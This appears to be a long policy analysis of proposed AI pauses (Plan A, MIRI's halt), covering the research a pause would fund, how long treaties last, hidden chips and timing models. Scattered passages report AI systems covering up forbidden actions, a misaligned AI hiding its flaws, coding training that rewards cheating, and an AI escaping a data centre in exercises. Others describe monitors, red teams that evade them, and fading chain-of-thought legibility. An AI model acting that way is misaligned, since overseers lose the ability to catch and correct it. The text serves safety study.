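Séb Krier, who works for an AI developer and used to work for the British government, opposes Plan A for a different reason. He thinks trial and error is still the best way for societies to deal with new technology, except for a few dangers such as biological weapons. He objects that Plan A would fix too much in advance, including which research is allowed and how many chips and robots the world may have. Krier also argues that people need to develop a technology to understand it, and that they would know much less about AI now if they had paused at GPT-2 in 2019.

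The AI Futures Project argues in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) that Plan A would allow far more experimentation than a race. In a race, developers would have a few months at most to try out alignment methods before they had to rely on their AIs. Plan A would give them about ten years. Many private companies would test different approaches, regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous practices, and outside researchers could learn from the results.

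Both sides agree that safety research goes more slowly when people pause AI at a low level of capability, such as GPT-2's. This is why Plan A would continue to roughly the most capable AI that people can still control. Krier's GPT-2 example is therefore a better argument against Plan S than against Plan A. Even so, a halt in 2026 would leave researchers with models that are vastly more capable than GPT-2 and that nobody yet understands well.

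The authors were less convincing when they accused Krier of misrepresenting them. One reader replied that forcing companies to publish their research is a very large change, and that someone could fairly say it settles too much at the start. In the same discussion, one of the authors admitted that most training data would stay in a closed database that only AIs could fully audit. Outsiders would therefore have less evidence to learn from than the phrase "total research transparency" suggests.

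Trial and error also works only if people notice their errors in time. Kokotajlo pointed out to 80,000 Hours that a misaligned AI that understood its situation might hide the problem until it no longer needed to. More time would give researchers more chances to find such an AI, but they would still need a way to recognize it.

### Could AI stay at expert level for years?

In the scenario's forecast, AI would go from top-expert level to superintelligence in about two months if nobody intervened. Plan A would pause AI between those levels for five years while people ran enormous numbers of copies. One reader thought this was impossible and expected millions of AIs as capable as the great mathematician John von Neumann to produce superintelligence within a few years, regardless of the rules.

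One of the authors asked who would build it. Inspectors would watch all research on legal chips, and a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. In the authors' model, such a project has about a 10% chance of reaching even top-expert level undetected before 2040. This is a reasonable answer about covert projects, but the reader was also worried about the legal AIs. People would rely on them for most of the world's intellectual work, including much of the monitoring, and might gradually lose the ability to notice what the AIs were doing.

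The ceiling would be hard to define because AI improves unevenly. In the scenario, the pause begins once AI equals or surpasses the best experts in every field. By the time it matches them in its weakest field, it may be far better than any human in others, perhaps including hacking or persuasion. Regulators could set a separate limit for each dangerous skill, but the pause would then have to start earlier, and the AIs might be less useful for research.

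### How close AI is in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend continues, the time until they reach 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year, is:

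3.6 × log₂(2,000 ÷ 27) ≈ 22 months

That would be around the autumn of 2028, before the deal in Plan A begins.

The 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers testers can check, which is often impossible in research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers tasks closer to everyday work. In October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks people gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models.

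On OpenAI's own work, agents succeed about half the time at tasks that take people around three hours, compared with 27 hours in METR's tests. The two sets of tasks are not directly comparable, and OpenAI's staff probably choose work they think an agent can do. But at the rate of progress METR has measured, agents would close even a ninefold gap in less than a year. AI is still well below top-expert level in research, and it could get much closer before governments are ready to act.

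The choice between the plans would matter most if a deal began soon. Plan S would keep AI at a level where people still direct the research, and Plan A would let it improve until it could do the work of the best scientists. If companies reached top-expert level before any deal, stopping at a lower level would mean withdrawing existing models, and both plans would call for an immediate halt. Companies could easily reach that level first. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 exercises in which players take the parts of governments, companies and AIs, and the leaders often agreed to stop only after something alarming, such as an AI escaping from a data centre. By then it was usually too late.

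## What work must be done during a pause?

There are four main proposals for using the time a pause would gain. Researchers could study how AI models work and what they will be able to do, build systems with mathematical proofs about their behaviour, hand much of the alignment research to AIs, or make people more capable. These programmes need different resources, so a pause that suits one may hold back another.

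### Understanding the models

The science of intelligence that Miotti wants would let developers predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. Researchers would need a long series of training runs that differ in size, data and method, and would have to record their forecasts in advance, for example about whether each of the next ten models could carry out a cyberattack or deceive an examiner. The forecasts would have to be right nearly every time, even about abilities that appear suddenly, because a single missed ability could be dangerous.

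At first, a halt would help researchers test their theories, because they could check them against existing large models if developers handed over the training records. But explaining a known result is easier than predicting a new one, and MIRI's draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A theory tested only up to that limit would have to hold over a further 500-fold increase in training compute to cover the largest model of 2025. Plan A would let researchers test their theories on new models each time regulators raised the ceiling.

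Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. Its most ambitious aim has been to break a network down into parts that people can understand and explain how those parts produce its behaviour. If this worked, an inspector could look for a hidden goal without waiting for the model to act on it.

Two of the leading teams have moved away from that goal. Anthropic's team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have worked better, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and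 now prefers problems where it can measure progress.

This is some evidence that full understanding is out of reach, but it is weaker than it seems, because most of Lindsey's reasons are about urgency. Claude and other AIs have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to find out why. Developers have also relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but this reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

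A pause would let a team wait ten years for a theory, which it can't do if it expects a dangerous model next year. New models would also stop replacing the ones the team had just begun to understand.

One good test would be for a team to train a model with a hidden goal and ask a second team to find it by examining the model's internals. If the second team nearly always succeeded, even with models that tried to conceal their goals, then finding no hidden goal in a real system would be some evidence that it had none. The test isn't perfect, since a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

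A pause would also let developers choose designs that are easier to read. Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours the example of "neuralese", in which a model passes its thoughts forward as numbers instead of words. He supposed that this might be five times as efficient as a written chain of thought but defeat current alignment techniques. If methods improve threefold each year, giving up a factor of five sets a developer back by:

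ln 5 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.5 years

Few companies would accept that in a race. If every developer had to follow the same rule, none of them would lose its place.

### Systems with proofs about their behaviour

Formal verification, which *A Narrow Path* also called for, means proving that a program always meets its specification. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases somebody tried, a proof can cover every case, as long as its assumptions hold. A small program checks each step of the proof, so it doesn't matter who wrote it or whether they were honest, which is very useful when the author is an AI that nobody fully trusts.

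Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to apply this idea to AI. In its original design, scientists build a mathematical model of the setting in which the AI will act, such as an electricity grid. They also specify safety requirements, such as keeping the chance of a blackout below a certain level. A powerful AI then proposes a way to run the grid, along with a proof that the proposal meets these requirements. A simpler system, the gatekeeper, lets the AI act only if the proof is valid.

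Machine-checked mathematics in 2026 largely answered the objection that such proofs take far too long to write. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. In October, Axiom Math announced a checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Its agents finished in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

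AIs can do the same for software. Formal verification used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years.

Deciding what to prove is much harder. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians all agree on what that means. Nobody can write a similar line for "this AI will not harm people", because harm depends on what people value, what would have happened otherwise, and effects that may take decades to appear.

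Ordinary software has a milder version of the problem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs in which a program breaks an implicit rule for how it should work. Automated tools rarely catch these bugs, because the bugs don't cause the kinds of failure the tools detect. An engineer who never thought to state a rule would probably leave it out of the specification, and could then prove a faulty program correct.

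Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic developer who had Claude formalize some of the company's code and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it doesn't show that the code is correct, since a proof covers only the model and specification that somebody chose.

For an AI that acts in the world, the model of the world may also be wrong. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of disaster is at most *p* if the model is right, and there is a chance *q* that the model leaves out something important. Then:

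chance of disaster ≤ *p* + *q*

A proof that a system has a one-in-a-million chance of failing if the proof's model of the world is right is not very reassuring if there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong. Engineers have long experience with electricity grids and can make the chance of a wrong model small. But a model of a superintelligence's surroundings would have to include how people respond to it, and perhaps physics that it had discovered and they hadn't.

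The first successes will therefore probably be systems that do one job in a well-understood setting. A convincing result would be a power grid that ran for years under a gatekeeper without any serious failure that the scientists had left out of their model. Engineers could also use proofs to secure the software that contains a more general AI, although this wouldn't stop the AI from persuading an employee to let it out.

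A strict halt would hinder this work least, because it depends on mathematicians and engineers more than on huge training runs, and existing AI models can already write the proofs. It is much less clear that anyone could extend it to superintelligence.

### Alignment research by AIs

Plan A relies on AIs for most of the alignment research. Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours how this might work over the 2030s:

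1. Developers assume that their AIs may be misaligned. Whenever an AI does anything, several AIs from other companies monitor it. Other teams train AIs to get past the monitors, and developers fix the weaknesses they find.
2. With that protection in place, researchers study the AIs' faults, change the training and see what difference it makes. They also clean up the training data. Some of today's coding exercises are impossible to solve honestly, so training on them rewards cheating.
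3. By the middle of the decade, researchers have expert-level AIs with a very strong aversion to lying, and can explain how the training produced it. They still can't prove that the AIs would stay honest in every new situation.
4. These AIs look for stronger guarantees. They may design systems that are not purely neural networks and whose good behaviour people can prove. Each trusted generation then designs the next.

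In the last step, small errors could add up. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing on its good qualities, the chance of them surviving 50 generations would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. But if the risk of failure began at 1% and halved with each generation, the total risk would stay below 2% over any number of generations. Each generation would therefore have to be better at alignment than the last, as well as more capable.

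People would have to take most of the research on trust. If 10,000 reviewers could each keep up with 100 AI researchers working at human speed, they could check the work of a million. The workforce Kokotajlo imagines, a billion AIs thinking a hundred times as fast as people, would produce 100,000 times as much as they could check. Proof checkers and experiments would catch some mistakes. But alignment also involves conceptual questions, such as whether a test measures honesty or only the appearance of it, and persuasive wrong answers to such questions are hard to spot.

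A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the AIs in the scenario seem to acquire good philosophical judgement without anyone working to instil it. One of the authors agreed that this judgement might be very difficult to achieve, and wished they had thought about it more carefully.

MIRI's researchers doubt that developers would ever get as far as honest expert-level AIs. As Kokotajlo understands their view, the people in charge will first mistakenly approve AIs that only seem aligned. Scher and colleagues argue that automated alignment research can work only if early human-level AIs are aligned or if people can get useful work out of misaligned ones, and they think both are unlikely. OpenAI disbanded its team for automating alignment research, while Anthropic has made such automation a key focus. According to Scher and colleagues, no AI company had published a detailed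 plan for it by late 2025.

This objection is strongest against a company that has only a few months to decide. Under Plan A, people would have years for the early steps and could keep waiting if the results were poor. But they would still need to distinguish an honest AI from a good imitation of one, and interpretability can't yet do that reliably. Handing the research over to AIs would be a reasonable bet if researchers solved that problem, but otherwise more AI labour might just produce more convincing mistakes. Kokotajlo thinks people would probably succeed if they carried out Plan A really well, although he doesn't expect them to solve these problems in time in the real world.

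A strict halt would restrict this programme more than the others, since nobody could train better assistants. The loss would be smaller now than in 2025, because existing models already write long proofs and do a growing share of the leading companies' research.

### Making people more capable

Some people would rather enhance human researchers than depend on AIs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, considers this one of the most important things to work on during a pause. Alignment may be too hard for people as they are now, and enhanced humans would at least start with human values, which nobody knows how to give to an AI.

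Possible methods include gene editing, brain implants, and whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer. Emulated researchers could think quickly and work in large numbers, much like the AIs in Plan A, but they would be copies of people whose character others already knew.

One reader asked Kokotajlo why Plan S didn't include enhancing human intelligence, which the reader thought would be a good use of a long halt. The reader argued that if everyone's IQ were three standard deviations lower, nobody would be discussing the dangers of superintelligence, and that people three standard deviations higher might see options nobody has thought of. They also compared building superintelligence now to making an important, irreversible decision while drunk or tired.

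Kokotajlo doubted that intelligence enhancement would come soon enough. He thought it almost impossible to raise the whole population's IQ by three standard deviations (45 points) within 30 years, and very unlikely even within 60, partly because most people wouldn't accept the idea until the first enhanced children had grown up. After an increase that large, the average person would score as highly as about one person in 740 does today.

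The technology isn't ready either. A co-author of one proposal for editing the genes of living adults now considers that proposal far too optimistic, but expects embryo engineering to work within a couple of decades. If embryo engineering worked by 2045, the first children born from it would start their research careers around 2070.

Kokotajlo also questioned whether greater intelligence would make people more careful. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic are already very intelligent, yet they are racing to build superintelligence. Enhanced people might build it sooner. Implants could also impair people's judgement, and a million people might be using them before scientists had developed a safer version. The reader thought most enhanced people would want to stop anyone who raced, but had no direct evidence for this.

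Alignment research might need only a small group of enhanced people, who could be ready long before the rest of the population was enhanced. But governments could also recruit more people without enhancing them. If IQ scores follow a normal distribution, about 11 million people alive today are at least three standard deviations above average, and very few of them work on alignment. Enhancement would be worth waiting for only if it produced people who could solve problems that the best current researchers can't.

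Emulation might come sooner if AIs helped develop it. Rough notes by two Plan A authors estimate, with very low confidence, that it would take three to five years and cost perhaps trillions of dollars once fairly powerful AIs existed. Those AIs wouldn't exist under MIRI's halt. Emulations would also need rules of their own, because someone with a million fast copies of a good AI researcher could start an intelligence explosion.

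### Does time itself help?

Supporters often describe a pause as buying time, but alignment research needs other things too. The halt in MIRI's draft and the slower progress in Plan A would affect them differently:

| Input | MIRI's halt | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | More | More |
| Researchers | Some might move over from banned research, but fewer newcomers might join | Probably more |
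| Money | Less from companies, so governments would have to replace it | Companies keep investing |
| Compute | Enough to run and study existing models, but no large training runs | More, in monitored data centres |
| Strong models | Only those that already exist | Better ones until the ceiling stops rising |

Time alone has not produced much progress on AI alignment. People have worked on the problem since about 2001. In early 2026, one person who tried to measure their progress guessed that they had done 10% to 20% of the necessary work, nearly all of it in the previous five years. Capable language models became available in those years, which suggests that access to strong models matters a great deal. But the field also grew rapidly then, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

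The same person estimated that alignment research had taken very roughly 10,000 researcher-years so far. If that was 10% to 20% of the total, another 40,000 to 90,000 remain. Let *W* be the work that researchers can divide among themselves, *N* the number of researchers, and *S* the years of work that must happen in order. Then:

years needed = *S* + *W* ÷ *N*

If *W* is 60,000 and *S* is 8, the work would take 2,000 researchers 38 years, 20,000 researchers 11 years, and 200,000 researchers still more than eight years. These numbers are guesses, but they show that hiring can save decades at first and very little time later.

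Kokotajlo has good reasons to think that much of the work must be done in sequence. He told 80,000 Hours that developers would probably have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. Other scientists also need time to repeat important experiments, and new researchers take years to train. AIs that think quickly could shorten some of this, but not an experiment that has to run for a year.

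Money should be the easiest input to replace. Paying 20,000 researchers $500,000 each would cost $10 billion a year, or about eight days of Nvidia's revenue at its late-2026 rate. But AI companies now pay for much of the research, and they would have less reason to if they could no longer build the next model. If governments didn't replace that money quickly, a halt could at first shrink the field it was meant to help.

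A halt might free up compute, because many chips that companies had bought for training would be idle. Alignment researchers could use them to run thousands of experiments on existing models. But they couldn't test whether a new training method still worked on a large new model, which is often what they most need to know. To let them test this, the agreement would have to allow some monitored training runs above its usual limit.

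### Jobs, misuse and public reasoning

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, argues that people should prepare for a much wider range of problems than alignment, and rejects some people's assumption that AI will solve the rest if alignment succeeds. Scher and colleagues agree, and expect that world leaders would want at least several years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, even if alignment turned out to be easy.

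A halt would slow job losses but not stop them, because companies would continue to find new uses for existing models. Governments could use the time to test policies such as the public dividend in Plan A. They would do better to start while most people still have jobs, because workers who can strike have more influence than people who depend entirely on the state.

Time would clearly help against cyberattacks. Scher and colleagues think defenders might eventually secure all critical computer systems, but that attackers would probably get powerful AI first. If models stopped improving, the threat would grow more slowly and defenders could catch up, especially with the automated proofs that Anthropic has demonstrated. Biological weapons are a harder problem because defence may always cost more than attack. Governments might need to restrict access to the relevant AI abilities permanently.

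Better public reasoning would help people use the other results well. The AI Futures Project has a supplement to Plan A on using AI for this purpose. Kokotajlo also hopes for open-source lie detectors and privacy-preserving ways to monitor AI. He doubts that enhancing human intelligence would be clearly more valuable than this kind of work. But companies could use similar tools to persuade people of whatever suited the companies, so someone independent would have to test the tools.

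Some of this work could start before a pause. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work*, wants people to write detailed scenarios for other plans, because doing so often exposes difficulties that are easy to miss in a more abstract proposal. This would take few resources, and governments could compare the plans before they had to choose one. Much of the other research on Larsen's list would be relevant only once the world had slowed AI down.

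## How long could a pause hold, and how long should it last?

Most of the research people hope to finish during a pause would take a decade or more, and enhancing human researchers would take several decades. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says an agreement between the United States and China might not last that long, because either country could leave, a hidden project could catch up, or chips and methods could improve until even a small project was dangerous.

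### When members leave

Alexander's examples come from nuclear arms control, where the record is mixed. The table adds two agreements that have lasted.

| Agreement | In force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| START (United States and Russia) | December 1994 to December 2009 | Ran its full term |
| New START (United States and Russia) | February 2011 to February 2026 | Inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty then expired |
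| Iran nuclear deal | From January 2016 | The United States left in May 2018 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since March 1970 | North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving |
| Antarctic Treaty | Since June 1961 | No member has left |

START and New START limited the two largest nuclear arsenals for most of the 28 years before Russia suspended New START. The Iran deal lasted about 28 months before a new American president abandoned it. A 20-year pause that began in 2029 would have to survive five presidential elections. Senate approval would help, but it wouldn't guarantee that the pause lasted. The Senate approved the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and President Bush still withdrew the United States from it in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

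The Antarctic Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty have lasted, but they required less of the great powers than a pause would. Nobody had much use for military bases in Antarctica, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. START is a closer comparison because it restricted the two leading countries. But a country that secretly built a few hundred extra warheads would have gained little, since its rival could still have destroyed it. Someone who secretly built a superintelligence and kept control of it might gain a decisive advantage. However, leaders who expected to lose control of it would have less reason to cheat than any nuclear power did.

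### The odds over ten and twenty years

Lifland estimates a 35% to 40% chance that a deal fails within five years, split about evenly between the deal dissolving and the deal surviving but working much less well. He gives these numbers with wide error bars.

He doesn't extend them beyond five years. As an illustration, suppose the risk stays constant, so that a deal always has a 60% to 65% chance of getting through the next five years intact:

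| Years since the deal began | Chance that it is still intact |
|---|---|
| 5 | 60% to 65% |
| 10 | 36% to 42% |
| 20 | 13% to 18% |
| 30 | 5% to 8% |

By Lifland's estimate for Plan A, half of all deals would fail within seven or eight years, and a pause planned for 20 years would last about nine on average. Plan A needs about ten years, so it would probably end too early. The odds are worse for the 20-year pause in *A Narrow Path*, and worse still for the halt of several decades that MIRI's researchers think might be necessary. Lifland also guesses that a full halt would be more fragile than Plan A.

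The outlook is better if a weakened deal is still worth having. Deals have about an 18% to 20% chance of dissolving every five years. At that rate, 41% to 46% would still exist after 20 years, including weakened ones. New START was weakened in this way from 2023 to 2026, when it still existed in law but nobody was carrying out inspections.

A constant risk may also be too pessimistic, because deals that survive their early years are probably the sturdier ones. Suppose that half of all possible deals are solid, with a 95% chance of surviving any five years, and half are fragile, with a 30% chance. The average over the first five years is 62.5%, in the middle of Lifland's range. But about three quarters of the deals that survive those years are solid, and the chance of lasting 20 years is:

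0.5 × 0.95⁴ + 0.5 × 0.30⁴ ≈ 41%

With a constant risk and the same start, the figure would be 15%. START's history also suggests that superpowers can do better. At Lifland's rate, an agreement would have only a 6% to 9% chance of lasting 28 years.

Governments can also strengthen an agreement after they sign it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995. Inspectors gain experience, and countries that receive AI services through an agreement would lose those services by leaving. The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's data centres if the deal broke down. This might deter cheating, but it could tempt a government to strike early in a crisis.

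The risk could instead rise with time. The leaders who were frightened enough to sign would retire, and if nothing terrible happened, their successors might conclude that the danger had been exaggerated. Bostrom suggests that a pause could also bring a recession and lead people to see the world as a contest over limited resources, which would make cooperation harder. Negotiators can't know which pattern they will get, so it makes sense for researchers to do the most valuable work in the first five years.

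### Chips that inspectors miss

A deal can also fail while everyone still officially belongs to it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, which Russia admitted only in 1992. The convention had no inspections. All the serious plans for a pause include them, but inspectors won't find every chip.

*Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres so large that they need whole power plants to run them. Inspectors could trace the others through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. 80,000 Hours reports Kokotajlo as saying that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare.

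The paper then assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5% of its chips and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. It calculates that this project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself by doing AI research) and gain a decisive advantage.

In the scenario, the world's chips equal about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, and companies use around half of them for AI research and development. The hidden project has about 500,000. If that is 1.5% of one country's chips, the country has about 33 million, or a sixth of the world's total. One author explained that computing power is a main driver of progress, so a project with so little of it would move slowly. Plan A favours larger training runs over new algorithms partly to leave such a project fewer methods to steal.

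But 500,000 H100s is not a small project by the standards of 2025. If they worked at half of their full speed, they would perform:

500,000 × 10¹⁵ = 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second

They could repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in about 12 days. The estimate of a decade therefore depends on superintelligence needing far more computing power or many more discoveries than the models of 2025 did. If a hidden team could make those discoveries with relatively few experiments, it might need much less than a decade.

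The project's disadvantage also depends on what happens to legal chips. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, reports that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a country's own total grew at that rate, 1.5% of it would equal everything the country had:

ln(1 ÷ 0.015) ÷ ln 3.3 ≈ 3.5 years earlier

A hidden project would therefore fall further behind legal projects every year under Plan A, but under MIRI's halt it would have no legal competitors and could soon have the most capable AI in the world.

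Export controls provide some evidence that chips are hard to trace. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to study how restricted Nvidia chips probably still get there. Universities buy some, traders ship others through Southeast Asia, and one importer under American investigation has handled $4.6 billion worth. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that almost half of China's AI computing power probably comes from smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

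*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power more than a million of them, twice the hidden stock in Plan A.

These findings don't refute the 98.5% estimate. American officials can't enter Chinese data centres now, but inspectors could under a deal. A gigawatt of chips is hard to hide from satellites, and inspectors could count the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. But smuggling undermines sales records, because they list smuggled chips in the wrong country. If China wanted to hide chips, the easiest to hide would be those it had never officially bought.

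*Additional research for Plan A* says that Plan A's team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing and is still very uncertain.

Inspectors would at least have many years to find a project that slow. If they had a 20% chance of finding it each year, it would have only an 11% chance of staying hidden for ten years. In the scenario, better lie detectors and ways to monitor AI without exposing private data make both governments very confident by 2040 that no such project exists. One of its authors thinks inspectors would very likely find a project of this size even without those inventions, but is less sure in that case. Bostrom warns that accusations of cheating could themselves start a conflict, so false alarms are another danger.

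### When a small project is enough

Better chips and methods will keep making smaller projects dangerous. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander argues that a deal between governments that don't trust each other becomes impossible once a university's hardware is enough for a dangerous project, since anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He thinks modest measures could slow this process, but that stopping it might require authoritarian methods or a slowdown of the whole economy. He therefore wants people to finish their work within a few decades.

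How many decades a pause could hold depends on how much research needs large amounts of computing power. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested a version of Plan A that would let research on methods continue but severely restrict the supply of chips, and thought this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

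If a shortage of chips stopped 90% of progress, 20 years of research would achieve what two years do now. Efficiency usually triples each year, so it would improve ninefold over those 20 years. If the shortage stopped only half of progress, efficiency would improve by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. A lot of research would continue, since many useful innovations need little hardware, though those may be the less important ones.

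A reader of the announcement thought researchers would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. The reader wanted governments to treat such research as they have treated military radar since the Second World War, with security clearances and criminal penalties for sharing results. China and the United States would each keep officials in the other's laboratories at all times.

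This would keep the algorithm from the public but not from the two governments. Either government could then secretly run many superintelligent AIs without the other being able to tell. The deal would hold only if each government feared misaligned AI so much that it would refuse to run one even though its rival might, which takes much more conviction than signing a deal that inspectors can enforce. When someone asked what would happen then, the reader had no answer except that secrecy would delay the discovery, and thought human extinction would probably follow within three years of the discovery.

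### What waiting costs

Even if a pause could last forever, each year of it would mean deaths that an aligned superintelligence might have prevented. About 62 million people die each year, and Bostrom expects that such a system could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. At that rate, about 620 million people would die over ten years, equal to 7.5% of those now alive.

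That gives a crude way to judge a pause. If superintelligence would have saved all of those people, a ten-year pause must reduce the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 7.5 percentage points to save more lives than it loses. Lifland thinks Plan A would raise the chance of avoiding an AI takeover from 25% to 72%, which is far more than enough if most takeovers would kill everyone. Someone who thought the total risk was 5% couldn't justify a ten-year pause this way, even if it removed all of that risk.

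The real loss is probably smaller, because people would still have weaker AI during the pause. Alexander expects cures for cancer by 2035 under Plan A. Bostrom is less hopeful about quick results, since new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach patients worldwide.

Other catastrophes could happen during a pause. Alexander mentions nuclear war, engineered pandemics and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might not recognize). He worries much less about these than about AI over the next five years. But if people keep working on alignment, the risk from AI should fall while the other risks accumulate. He thinks this is a reason to wait decades rather than centuries.

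Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, examines this trade-off for humanity as a whole. People should stop waiting when another year would improve the chance of a safe launch by a smaller percentage than the chance that something else destroys civilization that year. Let *h* be the yearly risk from everything else and *r* the rate at which the risk from AI falls. The best time to launch is then when:

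risk from AI = *h* ÷ (*h* + *r*)

Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If *h* is 0.1%, people should wait 29 years, until the risk is about 0.9%. If *h* is 0.5%, they should wait only 14 years and accept a risk of about 4.5%. Nobody knows the value of *h*, and it could rise as biotechnology improves. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people who valued their own survival would accept an even higher risk.

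### Bostrom's model

Bostrom counts only people alive now in his timing model. This makes waiting look much worse, because an average person is far more likely to die in a given year than humanity is to die out. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If they had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Suppose first that they must launch superintelligence now or never, and that it has a probability *x* of killing everyone. Launching gives them a longer expected life if:

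(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

When people can wait, they should compare the lives they would lose with the safety they would gain. Let *p*₀ be the risk today, *g* the fraction by which safety research reduces it each year, and *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before superintelligence and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The best time to wait is:

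*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the result is negative, people should launch at once. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
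| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |
| *Risk at launch, after any wait* | *69%* | *19%* | *3.4%* | *1.0%* |

Someone who thinks the risk is very high and progress will be slow can therefore use Bostrom's model to defend a pause of decades. But under those assumptions, the model's optimal launch still has a 69% chance of killing everyone, which nobody who wants a long pause would accept. Even when safety improves by 10% a year, the risk at launch is almost one in five. The model's waits are short partly because it allows a launch at such high risk.

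Bostrom varies several assumptions. If people value future years 3% less for each year they have to wait, the 9.4-year wait becomes 11.3 years, because the distant benefits count for less. If life after superintelligence would also be much better, people should launch sooner. If they dislike gambling with their lives, they should wait somewhat longer.

A more detailed version lets the rate of safety progress vary. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they can study AGI itself, Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, slower progress for several years, and very slow progress after that. In many cases the best plan is what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

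Plan A also puts its long pause close to the end, though its pause at expert level lasts five years. MIRI's halt would come before the period in which Bostrom expects the fastest progress. But his argument assumes that people can stop at that moment and safely study the system. If AI went from expert level to superintelligence in two months, as Plan A forecasts would happen without a deal, they might miss the chance.

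Medical progress could also justify a longer pause. In the model, if new treatments cut the death rate by 90% before superintelligence arrived, the wait would grow from 9.4 years to about 32, because most people could expect to live through it. So if expert-level AIs cured most diseases in the 2030s, as hoped in Plan A, people would have much less reason to hurry.

### Objections to the model

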